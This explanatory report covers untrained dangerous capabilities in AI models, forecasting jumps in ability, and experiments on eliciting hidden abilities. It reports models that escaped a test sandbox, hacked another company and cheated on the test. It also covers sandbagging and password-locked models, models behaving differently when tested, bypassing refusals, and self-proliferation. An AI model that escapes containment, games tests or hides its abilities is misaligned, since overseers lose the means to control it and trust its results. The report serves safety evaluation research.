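# Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities that nobody trained, and noticing when their abilities jump

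## What counts as an untrained dangerous capability

An untrained dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as autonomous hacking or substantial help with biological weapons, and that developers designed no part of the training to produce. The training data or related skills may still have supplied it. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had not explicitly trained it to do so. Developers and governments look for such abilities because they want to know what a model can do before its public release, and they cannot learn this from the developers' intentions alone.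 They also have to look again later, since a model that testers judged safe can become dangerous when someone gives it new tools or information, or finds a new use for it.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts a skill as dangerous, rather than merely impressive, when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. Much then depends on what else the user has. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to a private individual, who still lacks centrifuges and fissile material. A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has the scientists and the plants, and might gain much more from the same text. Hacking requires very little beyond the model, because the whole operation runs on computers and the model can carry out the steps itself.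 Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have.

### How training produces abilities that nobody listed

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed it a huge amount of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and have it predict each token from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the penalty for that token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* approaches zero. The average penalty over all the text is called the loss, and pre-training consists of reducing it.

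Training can produce skills that the loss does not specify, such as arithmetic, French or chemistry. A model that can add will give a higher probability to "682" after "417 + 265 =" than a model that cannot, so the adjustments favour whatever internal machinery does addition. The same is true of any skill that makes some human writing easier to predict, and human writing includes attack code and virology papers.

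The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods of post-training, the next stage. The most relevant here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward the outputs they want. Sometimes the reward comes from human raters, who say which answer they prefer, and in mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check, such as running a program against its tests. Such a reward matches what developers want much more closely than next-token prediction does, but it specifies only the result and not how the model should reach it. As a model collects rewards for repairing programs, it gets better at reading unfamiliar code and working out where it breaks, which an attacker also needs to do. Carlini and colleagues explain Mythos Preview's abilities this way, saying that the general gains that made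 it better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

The phrase "not deliberately trained" is ambiguous. It may mean only that no reward or loss term referred to the ability. In pre-training, that is true of practically everything a model learns to do, wanted or not, so this meaning doesn't distinguish some abilities from others.

"Untrained" may also mean that the ability was absent from the training data, which is a much stronger claim and hard to establish. Developers rarely publish their training data, and it is unclear what would count as an example of the ability. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that nobody had known about, so the model cannot have memorised it. Carlini and colleagues test on unknown flaws for this reason. But the training data may still have included many articles on similar flaws in other programs.

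Often the ability comes from material in the training data that nobody sought out. Developers collect text in bulk, and that text includes papers on dangerous pathogens. For pathogens, developers can at least filter the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which doing so kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Hacking is presumably harder to filter out, since so much of it is ordinary programming skill.

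An ability still counts as untrained if the data supplied it by accident, but not if the developers built exercises to teach it. Outsiders can seldom check which of these happened. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in its tests that Mythos Preview was a step up in hacking, but such tests measure an ability, not its origin. Anthropic's statement does address the origin, but its wording, "not explicitly", would be compatible with a few security problems among the coding tasks. An untrained ability can also be expected. A developer might reasonably predict that a model that gets better at programming will get better at hacking, without ever having trained it to hack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "emergent capabilities" for those that arise unexpectedly and that people could hardly have predicted even with full knowledge of the training.

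### Where the worry comes from

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that when developers increase computing power, data and parameters (roughly, the number of weights) together, a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls along a power law. This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. Performance on a particular task may not improve so steadily. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in 2020 in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. Any one task accounts for only a small part of the text over which the loss is averaged, so performance on it can jump while the loss hardly changes. Researchers disagree about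 how sudden such gains really are.

Ganguli and colleagues also observed that, even without a sudden gain, a whole area of competence can go unnoticed because a language model accepts any text as input and nobody may yet have typed something that calls on it. They tried language models as recommendation systems, a job engineers normally give to specialised algorithms, and found that larger models did it increasingly well with hardly any training data for the purpose. Recommending products is benign, but they were concerned that a released model could also have harmful abilities its developers did not know about.

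A year later, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed a programme of testing to address this concern in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They warned that developers could unintentionally produce models skilled in deception, cyberattack or weapons design. They listed nine capabilities to test for. Some are offensive, such as hacking and persuasion. Others would help a system escape oversight, such as "self-proliferation", the ability to break out of its environment, earn money and use it to run other AI systems. They conceded that tests would miss some dangers, because nobody can anticipate every route to extreme harm.

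Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called this difficulty the "unexpected capabilities problem" in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They concluded that regulators who watch only sensitive settings such as policing or critical infrastructure, the focus of many proposed rules, will miss a dangerous ability that reaches people outside those settings, including criminals. Developers also cannot design safeguards specifically for an ability they do not know about, and they may learn how much secrecy a model needed only after publishing it.

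### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do when someone tries hard to elicit it, whether or not the system does it by default. A propensity is what the system tends to do unprompted. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a similar definition of capability from Harding and Sharadin, in which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because it is not obvious what trying means for a language model.

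Testers try to draw out a model's abilities by varying the prompts, supplying tools, allowing more computation or training the model further. They call this elicitation. A poor score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step improved its performance considerably. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more skilled or better-funded user could draw out.

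Refusals reflect a model's propensity. A chatbot that declines to write malicious software may still be able to write it, and people have bypassed refusals by methods as simple as putting the request in the past tense. Testers who want to measure ability therefore often ask for a helpful-only model, a version whose trained refusals the developer has removed.

CSIS notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned (departing from what its developers and users intend), because it may obediently help a malicious user. A weak model may also break rules while trying to be useful, yet do little damage. Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. This strict rule gives a model no credit for behaving well, but it makes sense because malicious users will look for ways round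 the good behaviour. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which weakens the evidence that they behave well. Shevlane and colleagues would still allow the release of a model rated highly dangerous, given very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about its behaviour.

### The form of a risk assessment

Before releasing a model, a developer hopes to be able to say that the model, with certain affordances and used by certain people in a certain domain, cannot do X, so the risk is low. X is often a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer has promised further safeguards or analysis. Affordances are the tools, permissions, information and connections that the deployed system has. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of e-mail: a model may have the ability to correspond with strangers,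 but it cannot use that ability until somebody connects it to a mail server. The people and the domain make up the intended use, the purposes and settings for which the developer offers the system and has assessed it. Similarly, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of risk, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

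Suppose a bank wants a chatbot for its customers. The chatbot can read questions and write replies, but it cannot run code. Testers put the underlying model in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where they measure whether it carries out a whole attack, and it fails every time. The developer concludes that the chatbot will not enable the bank's customers to break into company networks.

When testers say a model "cannot" do something, they are inferring from its failures in their own attempts that other people's attempts would fail too. That inference is unsound from the start if the elicitation gap is wide. Testers' assumptions about the model's affordances can also be wrong from the start. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a hacking test had escaped their supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems belonging to another AI company,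 Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as related by CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test.

A sound assessment can become outdated when the model changes. The developer may replace the model with a successor or fine-tune it (train it further) on data from its use. A customer's fine-tuning also counts, since it alters the weights. Shevlane and colleagues suggest matching the amount of re-testing to the size of the change, which could be measured by the extra training as a percentage of the original or by the improvement on key benchmarks. Both measures are rough. If a single ability can improve sharply while the average rises slowly, a modest update might conceal a capability jump, which is a gain clearly larger than expected from the earlier trend, or sudden success on tasks where the model's predecessors failed. The change would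 also barely show on a benchmark near saturation, where models score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

The system around a model can change while the model's weights stay the same. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, whose overall abilities vary with her tools. A model's tools include calculators, search engines and scaffolds, which are software that lets a model plan, use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. If the bank later lets its chatbot run code so that it can draw charts, one premise of the old conclusion no longer holds, although the model is the same. Such changes can also happen without the developer, because a model might one day use other models as tools, including models that did not exist when it was tested.

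Finally, people may put the same system to a different use. The video game *AI Dungeon* ran on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-play, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. According to Ganguli and colleagues, a product that seemed to have one purpose therefore had GPT-3's full range of abilities. The users can also change. An assessment that considered only novices does not apply to trained experts or well-equipped laboratories, who may have lacked only what the model provides.

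The first evidence on whether a model really lacks a dangerous ability comes from theory and studies of training, experiments on whether tests can find an ability that a model does not show, tests before release, and open-ended searches for abilities that nobody has named. Trend statistics, comparisons of the same model with and without added access, case reports, and monitoring in use help show whether the conclusion still holds. Company and legal rules determine when someone has to test the model again.

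## Why untrained abilities appear, and whether their arrival can be predicted

A developer planning a larger model would like to know what it will be able to do before paying to train it. Researchers have studied this by training small models, sometimes hundreds of them, and recording when each ability appears. This research explains fairly well how a model can acquire an ability nobody intended. It is much less useful for predicting when a particular ability will appear, and it provides almost no information about abilities nobody has thought to test.

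### Transfer, combination and connection

A skill that a model learns for one purpose may serve another. Carlini and colleagues, for example, attribute Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general gains in programming. There is also statistical evidence that language models' skills rise together. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) gathered the scores of 77 models on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other subjects, then found the weighted averages of these scores that best captured the differences between models. A single average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together for about 97%. Models with higher scores also did better as agents, working through a task over many rounds of action, and programming scores were especially informative about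 agent performance.

A larger training run improves most skills, so the scores would rise together even if the skills did not help each other. Although the pattern does not prove transfer, it suggests that a developer who improves a model in general should expect its dangerous skills to improve too, unless there is a specific reason they wouldn't.

Skills can also combine. A model that can find a flaw in a program and write code may be able to write an attack, even if no training example combined the two. Nobody could check every combination, since 1,000 skills make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

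Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, observed a very simple case of combination inside small language models. Each model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. This takes at least two attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on for its next prediction. One head attends to the preceding token, and another copies from the right place in the first run of the sequence. The researchers took a copy of a model saved just before it could do the task and imposed on it the attention patterns of a slightly later copy that could. This recovered most of the later copy's performance, so the earlier copy evidently had nearly everything else the task required, although this had barely shown in its score.

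*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Lu and colleagues attribute the supposedly new abilities of large models entirely to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is picking up a task from examples in the prompt. They conclude that the abilities are not truly emergent. This matters little for safety, because an attack does the same damage even if the model assembled it from existing knowledge and skills.

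Finally, a model may connect facts scattered through its training data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of distance and direction between well-known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no document said so. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the place in question, so each document revealed little about where the place was. After about 5,000 examples for each place, the researchers asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances again or letting it reason in writing. Across the five places, it gave the right name 56% of the time on average. An ordinary GPT-3.5 did worse when given up to 200 of the same statements in its prompt. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to have worked out the answer during training, when nobody could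 have observed it doing so.

Other models in the study saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed arithmetic function and could then write down its definition, at least for simple functions. They were unreliable on harder cases, and beat the baseline by only 6% when asked to compose two functions they had learned separately. Treutlein and colleagues judged that the models of 2024 were unlikely to connect facts in this way where it mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, and today's models are much stronger than either, so that judgment may no longer hold.

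### Removing the data

If a model can work out a fact from hints, deleting the dangerous documents might not keep it ignorant. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well deletion works by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, they first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, in the version where a model cannot compare the answer options. Their general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably suffer.

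The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models in which the researchers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. So in these models the knowledge depended on particular documents, and the remaining text did not contain enough hints to replace them.

However, the filtered models could still use the knowledge when it was given to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with the help of another language model and supplied, with each question, a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models performed well. An assessment which found that such a model lacked the knowledge would therefore no longer hold once somebody connected the model to a search engine. It is less clear how much this matters, because a non-expert could answer the questions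 from the abstracts. They tested reading comprehension, and making a weapon requires far more than that. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person with the search engine could look up the same material without the model.

The little evidence so far suggests that filtering training data works better on larger models, though they might be better at filling the gaps it leaves. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger models. Undoing the effect of filtering also took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning than undoing other safeguards.

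Filters miss some of the text they are meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that researchers once got basic French from an early language model whose training data seemed to contain none. Unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that judges whole documents must either let some of it through or discard a lot of good text. All of these experiments concern knowledge of a subject, so they provide little evidence about filtering out a skill such as hacking.

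### Are the sudden gains real?

The debate about whether abilities arrive suddenly began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and it collected dozens of examples, including GPT-3's arithmetic. Another example is understanding a word in its context. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of this, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame. They suggested training a different kind of model. Google later got well above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general kind, by going from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, which showed that GPT-3's developers had drawn the wrong conclusion about larger models from the failure of smaller ones.

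Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness comes from the scoring. If the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, then *p*, the probability of getting a token right, rises smoothly too. If an answer needs *L* correct tokens and the errors are independent, the model gets full marks with probability *p* to the power *L*. For a long answer, this stays close to zero over most of the range of *p* and then climbs steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens, roughly *L*(1 − *p*), falls steadily as *p* rises.

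"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using models of the GPT-3 family that had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scoring the same answers by the number of wrong tokens made the jump disappear. Even with all-or-nothing scoring, the small models scored slightly above chance once the test had enough questions to detect it. A test with 100 questions will usually miss an ability that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two ways of scoring, both of which give no partial credit.

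Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks, they found that the loss was already improving while the scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, since jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model has no long answer to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that scoring a model on whether it picks the best option is also all-or-nothing. When they looked instead at the probabilities that Google's LaMDA model gave each option, its jumps disappeared too.

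It is hard to agree with Schaeffer, who told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the finding could perhaps put to rest the worry about larger models with unpredictable abilities. Harm is often all-or-nothing as well. For example, if an attack on a computer network needs 30 steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability *p*^30.

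| Chance of getting each step right (*p*) | Average number of correct steps out of 30 | Chance of getting all 30 right (*p*^30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

A score that gives partial credit, like the one in the middle column, improves gradually. The owner of the network cares about the right-hand column, because an attack that gets 24 steps right and fails at the others may do no damage. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection, that in many settings relevant to policy the quantity that matters may really be discontinuous.

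A small error in forecasting *p* can cause a large error in forecasting the harm. If a developer predicts 0.95 and the true value is between 0.92 and 0.98, the chance of a complete attack is between 8% and 55%.

Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. A single step that the model can never do will block the attack, however good it is at the other 29. Retrying failed steps, on the other hand, makes success more likely. Suppose a model with *p* = 0.80 notices its mistakes and can retry each failed step once. It then gets each step right with probability 0.96, and the whole attack succeeds 29% of the time instead of 0.1%. A modest improvement in catching errors could therefore look like a jump in hacking ability. An attacker can also improve the odds by starting over, since a thousand independent attempts at the whole attack with *p* = 0.80 give a 71% chance of at least one success.

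Schaeffer and colleagues' argument gives testers a good reason to score the individual steps of an attack. A model's improvement from 24 correct steps to 27 is easy to see, and it comes well before the attack regularly succeeds. But this helps only with attacks that somebody has already thought of and broken into steps.

### Forecasting from smaller models

According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists do not think the scoring argument fully explains away emergence. Some of the best evidence for their view comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, regardless of size. On eight of the tests, scores rose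 steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of examination questions and mathematical word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss had fallen to about 2.2. The turning point remained when they used graded scores for the two examination tests, although one of the graded scores had begun to improve before it.

The loss threshold of 2.2 holds for one body of text, one way of splitting it into tokens and one model design, so a developer cannot rely on it in its own training runs. A developer also cannot know the threshold for a new ability until some model crosses it.

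Chance also affects when an ability appears. Every training run starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 different seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size would have seen repeated failures and then a sudden jump, at a size that depended on the seed. The clusters remained when they used a graded score, so the jump in an individual model was real here, even though the probability of success changed smoothly.

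Zhao and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. They reset the last layers of the half-billion-parameter version and retrained it 80 times with different seeds. Some copies relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and others kept scoring near zero, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version relearned it consistently. Baherwani and colleagues found that chance also affects when a model learns an ability. They examined ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models tended to learn it earlier. A developer who trains one small pilot model and finds that it lacks an ability may therefore just have had an unlucky seed.

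Forecasts improve when they draw on many models. Ruan and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the results of 47 weaker models and used them to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and answering questions in Persian. The curves predicted where performance would start to rise sharply much more accurately than forecasts based on the amount of computing power used in training. Ruan and colleagues also registered their predictions in May 2024, and these held up for models released over the next few months, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. On this evidence, many abilities seemed unpredictable only because earlier studies had so few models. However, the method fails if every weaker model scores exactly at chance, because the data then can't show where the curve should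 rise.

Snell and colleagues worked on that harder case. They started from the observation that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. They described a model's score as

*A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the loss from pre-training and *B* is the score at chance. The score stays at *B* until the loss falls below *E*, the point of emergence, and then rises at a rate given by *A*. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data, *D*, and found that *E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C* fitted the results well, with *k*, α and *C* estimated from the data. They then followed this curve back to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt, which gave them a prediction of *E* for models without any fine-tuning.

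The researchers checked their predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They also left out the stronger copies to see how far ahead the method worked. On a broad examination test, the ability appeared at 4.3 times the computing power of the best model they needed for the forecast. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for common sense. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts, which spanned a thousandfold difference in computing power but concerned abilities that the smaller models already showed.

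The method is awkward to use for dangerous abilities, because somebody has to collect examples of the dangerous task and train a model on them. Snell and colleagues also warn that it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Agents are the systems people worry about most in hacking.

Another approach is to monitor a model's internals during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this with 30 tiny models and an ability whose internal precursor researchers already knew. The precursor appeared about 975 steps before the ability, or roughly 15% of the training run. Howe then built an artificial language designed to make the method fail, and the precursor also appeared in all ten models that could not acquire the ability. Requiring a second signal removed these false alarms. This is encouraging for abilities whose mechanism researchers understand,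 but nobody understands the mechanism by which a language model plans an attack.

### From small models to a frontier model

The largest model that any of these teams trained from scratch was Du and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, and most were far smaller. Frontier models are larger, and they also get much of their skill from reinforcement learning after pre-training, and more from tools. Neither has to lower the pre-training loss, which is where Du's and Snell's forecasts start. Snell and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to models trained in other ways.

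Small experiments are most useful for showing that something can happen. After the City 50337 experiment, a developer can't assume that a model doesn't know a fact just because no training document states it. Larger models tend to acquire abilities earlier and more often, so a dangerous ability in a small model is a good reason to expect it in a larger one with the same kind of training, but its absence from the small model is little reassurance about the larger one.

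Every forecast described here also began with an existing test with known answers. A developer can write such a test for a 30-step attack on a particular network, but not for an ability nobody has thought of. Even with a good test, forecasts don't reach far ahead. If the next model will use ten times the computing power of the last, and the last still scores at chance, the forecast would have to reach further than Snell and colleagues managed on any of their four tests. The developer can then find out whether the new model has the ability only by testing it, preferably while it is still training.

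## Experiments on whether tests can find an ability a model does not show

When a model fails a test for an ability, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can perform identically until someone trains them further.

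The elicitation gap can be large. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute cites research in which better prompts, tools and similar techniques improved models as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training computation would have. Models that can tell a test from real use may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Researchers know of only a few natural cases in which testers missed a model's ability, so they create artificial ones. They take a model with a known ability, hide that ability, and try to recover it with methods a tester could use on an unfamiliar model. Because they know how well the model can do, they can measure how much of the ability each method recovers.

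### Password-locked models

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, a model possesses a capability if it would perform well when given some prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a tester can ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but can't paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. The capability is hidden from testers who don't know a prompt that works.

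To hide a capability, the researchers fine-tuned a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to answer as a much weaker model would. For programming, the strong model was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and the weak one was Pythia-1B, with 1 billion. The resulting model programmed badly without the password, but the researchers could use the password to confirm that it still had the skill.

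For four tasks, they then tried to recover the skill without the password by fine-tuning the locked model on good answers to other problems. For programming and mathematics, these answers came from GPT-4.

| Task | Number of problems | Good answers needed to recover most of what training could recover | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Often one | Close to the score with the password |
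| Mathematics | 12,500 | Often one | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining mistakes in programs | 3,726 | A few | Well below the score with the password |
| Multiple-choice examination questions | 15,439 | A few hundred | Close to the score with the password |

One example can't teach a model to program, so it presumably just moves the model away from imitating the weak one, and the model then uses the skill it already had. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice questions took more examples because a single letter contains much less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

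In a model with both programming and mathematics locked, training on one usually restored the other, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked was much less effective at restoring the locked ones. A tester worried about a hidden hacking ability therefore can't count on recovering it by training the model on an unrelated subject.

The method did worse when the good answers were hard for the model to imitate. This is probably why it did poorly on the task of explaining mistakes, where the researchers had built the strong behaviour by reinforcement learning and then tried to recover it with a different kind of reference answer. When they used the strong model's own answers, they recovered nearly all of the ability.

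Poor training answers were a more serious problem. The researchers trained the locked model on solutions by Llama-7B, a weaker model that often got the problems wrong. The locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below its own real ability, and adding more of these solutions did not close the gap. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, this weakens the conclusions Anthropic drew when it tested Claude 3 for weapons-related and hacking abilities after training it on answers from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with any model whose hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write its training examples.

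When people can recognise good answers but not write them, reinforcement learning is an alternative. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on 64 of the best attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability to write programs and explain mistakes. It worked much less well on mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B solves problems so rarely that there is almost nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens.

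### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

A year later, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several recovery methods in a benchmark called *The Elicitation Game* (2025). One method was steering, which changes a model's activations (the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text) without changing its weights. The benchmark included password-locked models and models protected by circuit-breaking, a safeguard that diverts the activations behind unwanted answers. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but steering could not, and only fine-tuning worked on programming. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

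The success of prompting is weak evidence that it can find hidden abilities, because the locks may have been easy to bypass. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to build models that resist clever prompts, and they warned against using their models to judge prompting.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Researchers from AISI and two other organisations split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities, and the second team had to identify those two. Prompting did not reliably reveal the hidden abilities. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task revealed them in both models, although for one of them the researchers established this only after the game, because the second team had run out of time.

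Whether a demonstration worked depended on the task it came from. One model hid its abilities in many subjects, and a demonstration from one subject usually helped with the others. The second model hid only its skill at a set of hacking challenges, and demonstrations from other subjects did not restore it. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help either, and mostly lowered their scores. This is a problem for developers, who often use models trained this way, called helpful-only models, to find out what a model can do.

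Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some models that were hiding nothing, in one case by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. Partly for this reason, the team classified only two of the five models correctly even when it could train them. These false alarms are a serious problem for catching a model that hides its abilities. They matter less to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, since an outsider who can fine-tune the model could get the same improvement.

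A large gain can still be misleading. The model that hid its hacking skill improved by about 35 points after training on one demonstration but by only 13 when given the password, so the training evidently did more than unlock the hidden skill.

Le and colleagues have since shown that steering can work if it is done differently. Suppose *h* is the list of activations at some layer, and *v* is the direction (a list of the same length, scaled to length one) along which the locked and unlocked states differ. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount of *v*. Le and colleagues replace *h* with

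*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*\**v*,

which removes whatever amount of *v* was there and inserts *t*\*, the amount found in the unlocked state. In one model they moved this amount gradually from its locked to its unlocked value. Accuracy stayed low for roughly the first 60% of the way and then rose sharply. A push that is a little too small therefore achieves nothing, which would explain the earlier failures.

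The new method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked multiple-choice scores on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered about as much. On two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the method recovered 99% and 94%, but on a third it recovered only 44%. On programming tasks, it worked on models specialised for code but was unreliable on a general one. It failed on the circuit-broken models, where the safeguard acts again at later layers and undoes the change.

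A direction that Le and colleagues found with school science questions also brought out withheld knowledge of hazardous subjects, so a tester may not need dangerous examples. However, they calculated *v* and *t*\* by comparing the model's activations with and without the password. A tester who doesn't know the password would need another way to observe the model performing well. Fine-tuning needs only correct answers, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes it as the most widely adopted approach.

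### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the same idea to a real decision in 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. Anyone can download and change such a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious users can undo its safety training or fine-tune it for harmful purposes. A test of the unmodified model would therefore be weak evidence of what an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, as an attacker might.

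The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. Then they trained it in biology and hacking. They left out OpenAI's third category of severe risk, AI systems that improve themselves, because they judged that the model was far from dangerous there and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this.

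For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it public and internal collections of biology questions, along with laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they gave it a command line and 264 challenges from security competitions, which require breaking into a small system and retrieving a hidden string of text. It could also browse the web, but they blocked sites that published the solutions.

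OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model, o3. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model counts as a significant aid to severe harm under OpenAI's rules. If the modified gpt-oss was no better than o3, it should also be below that level.

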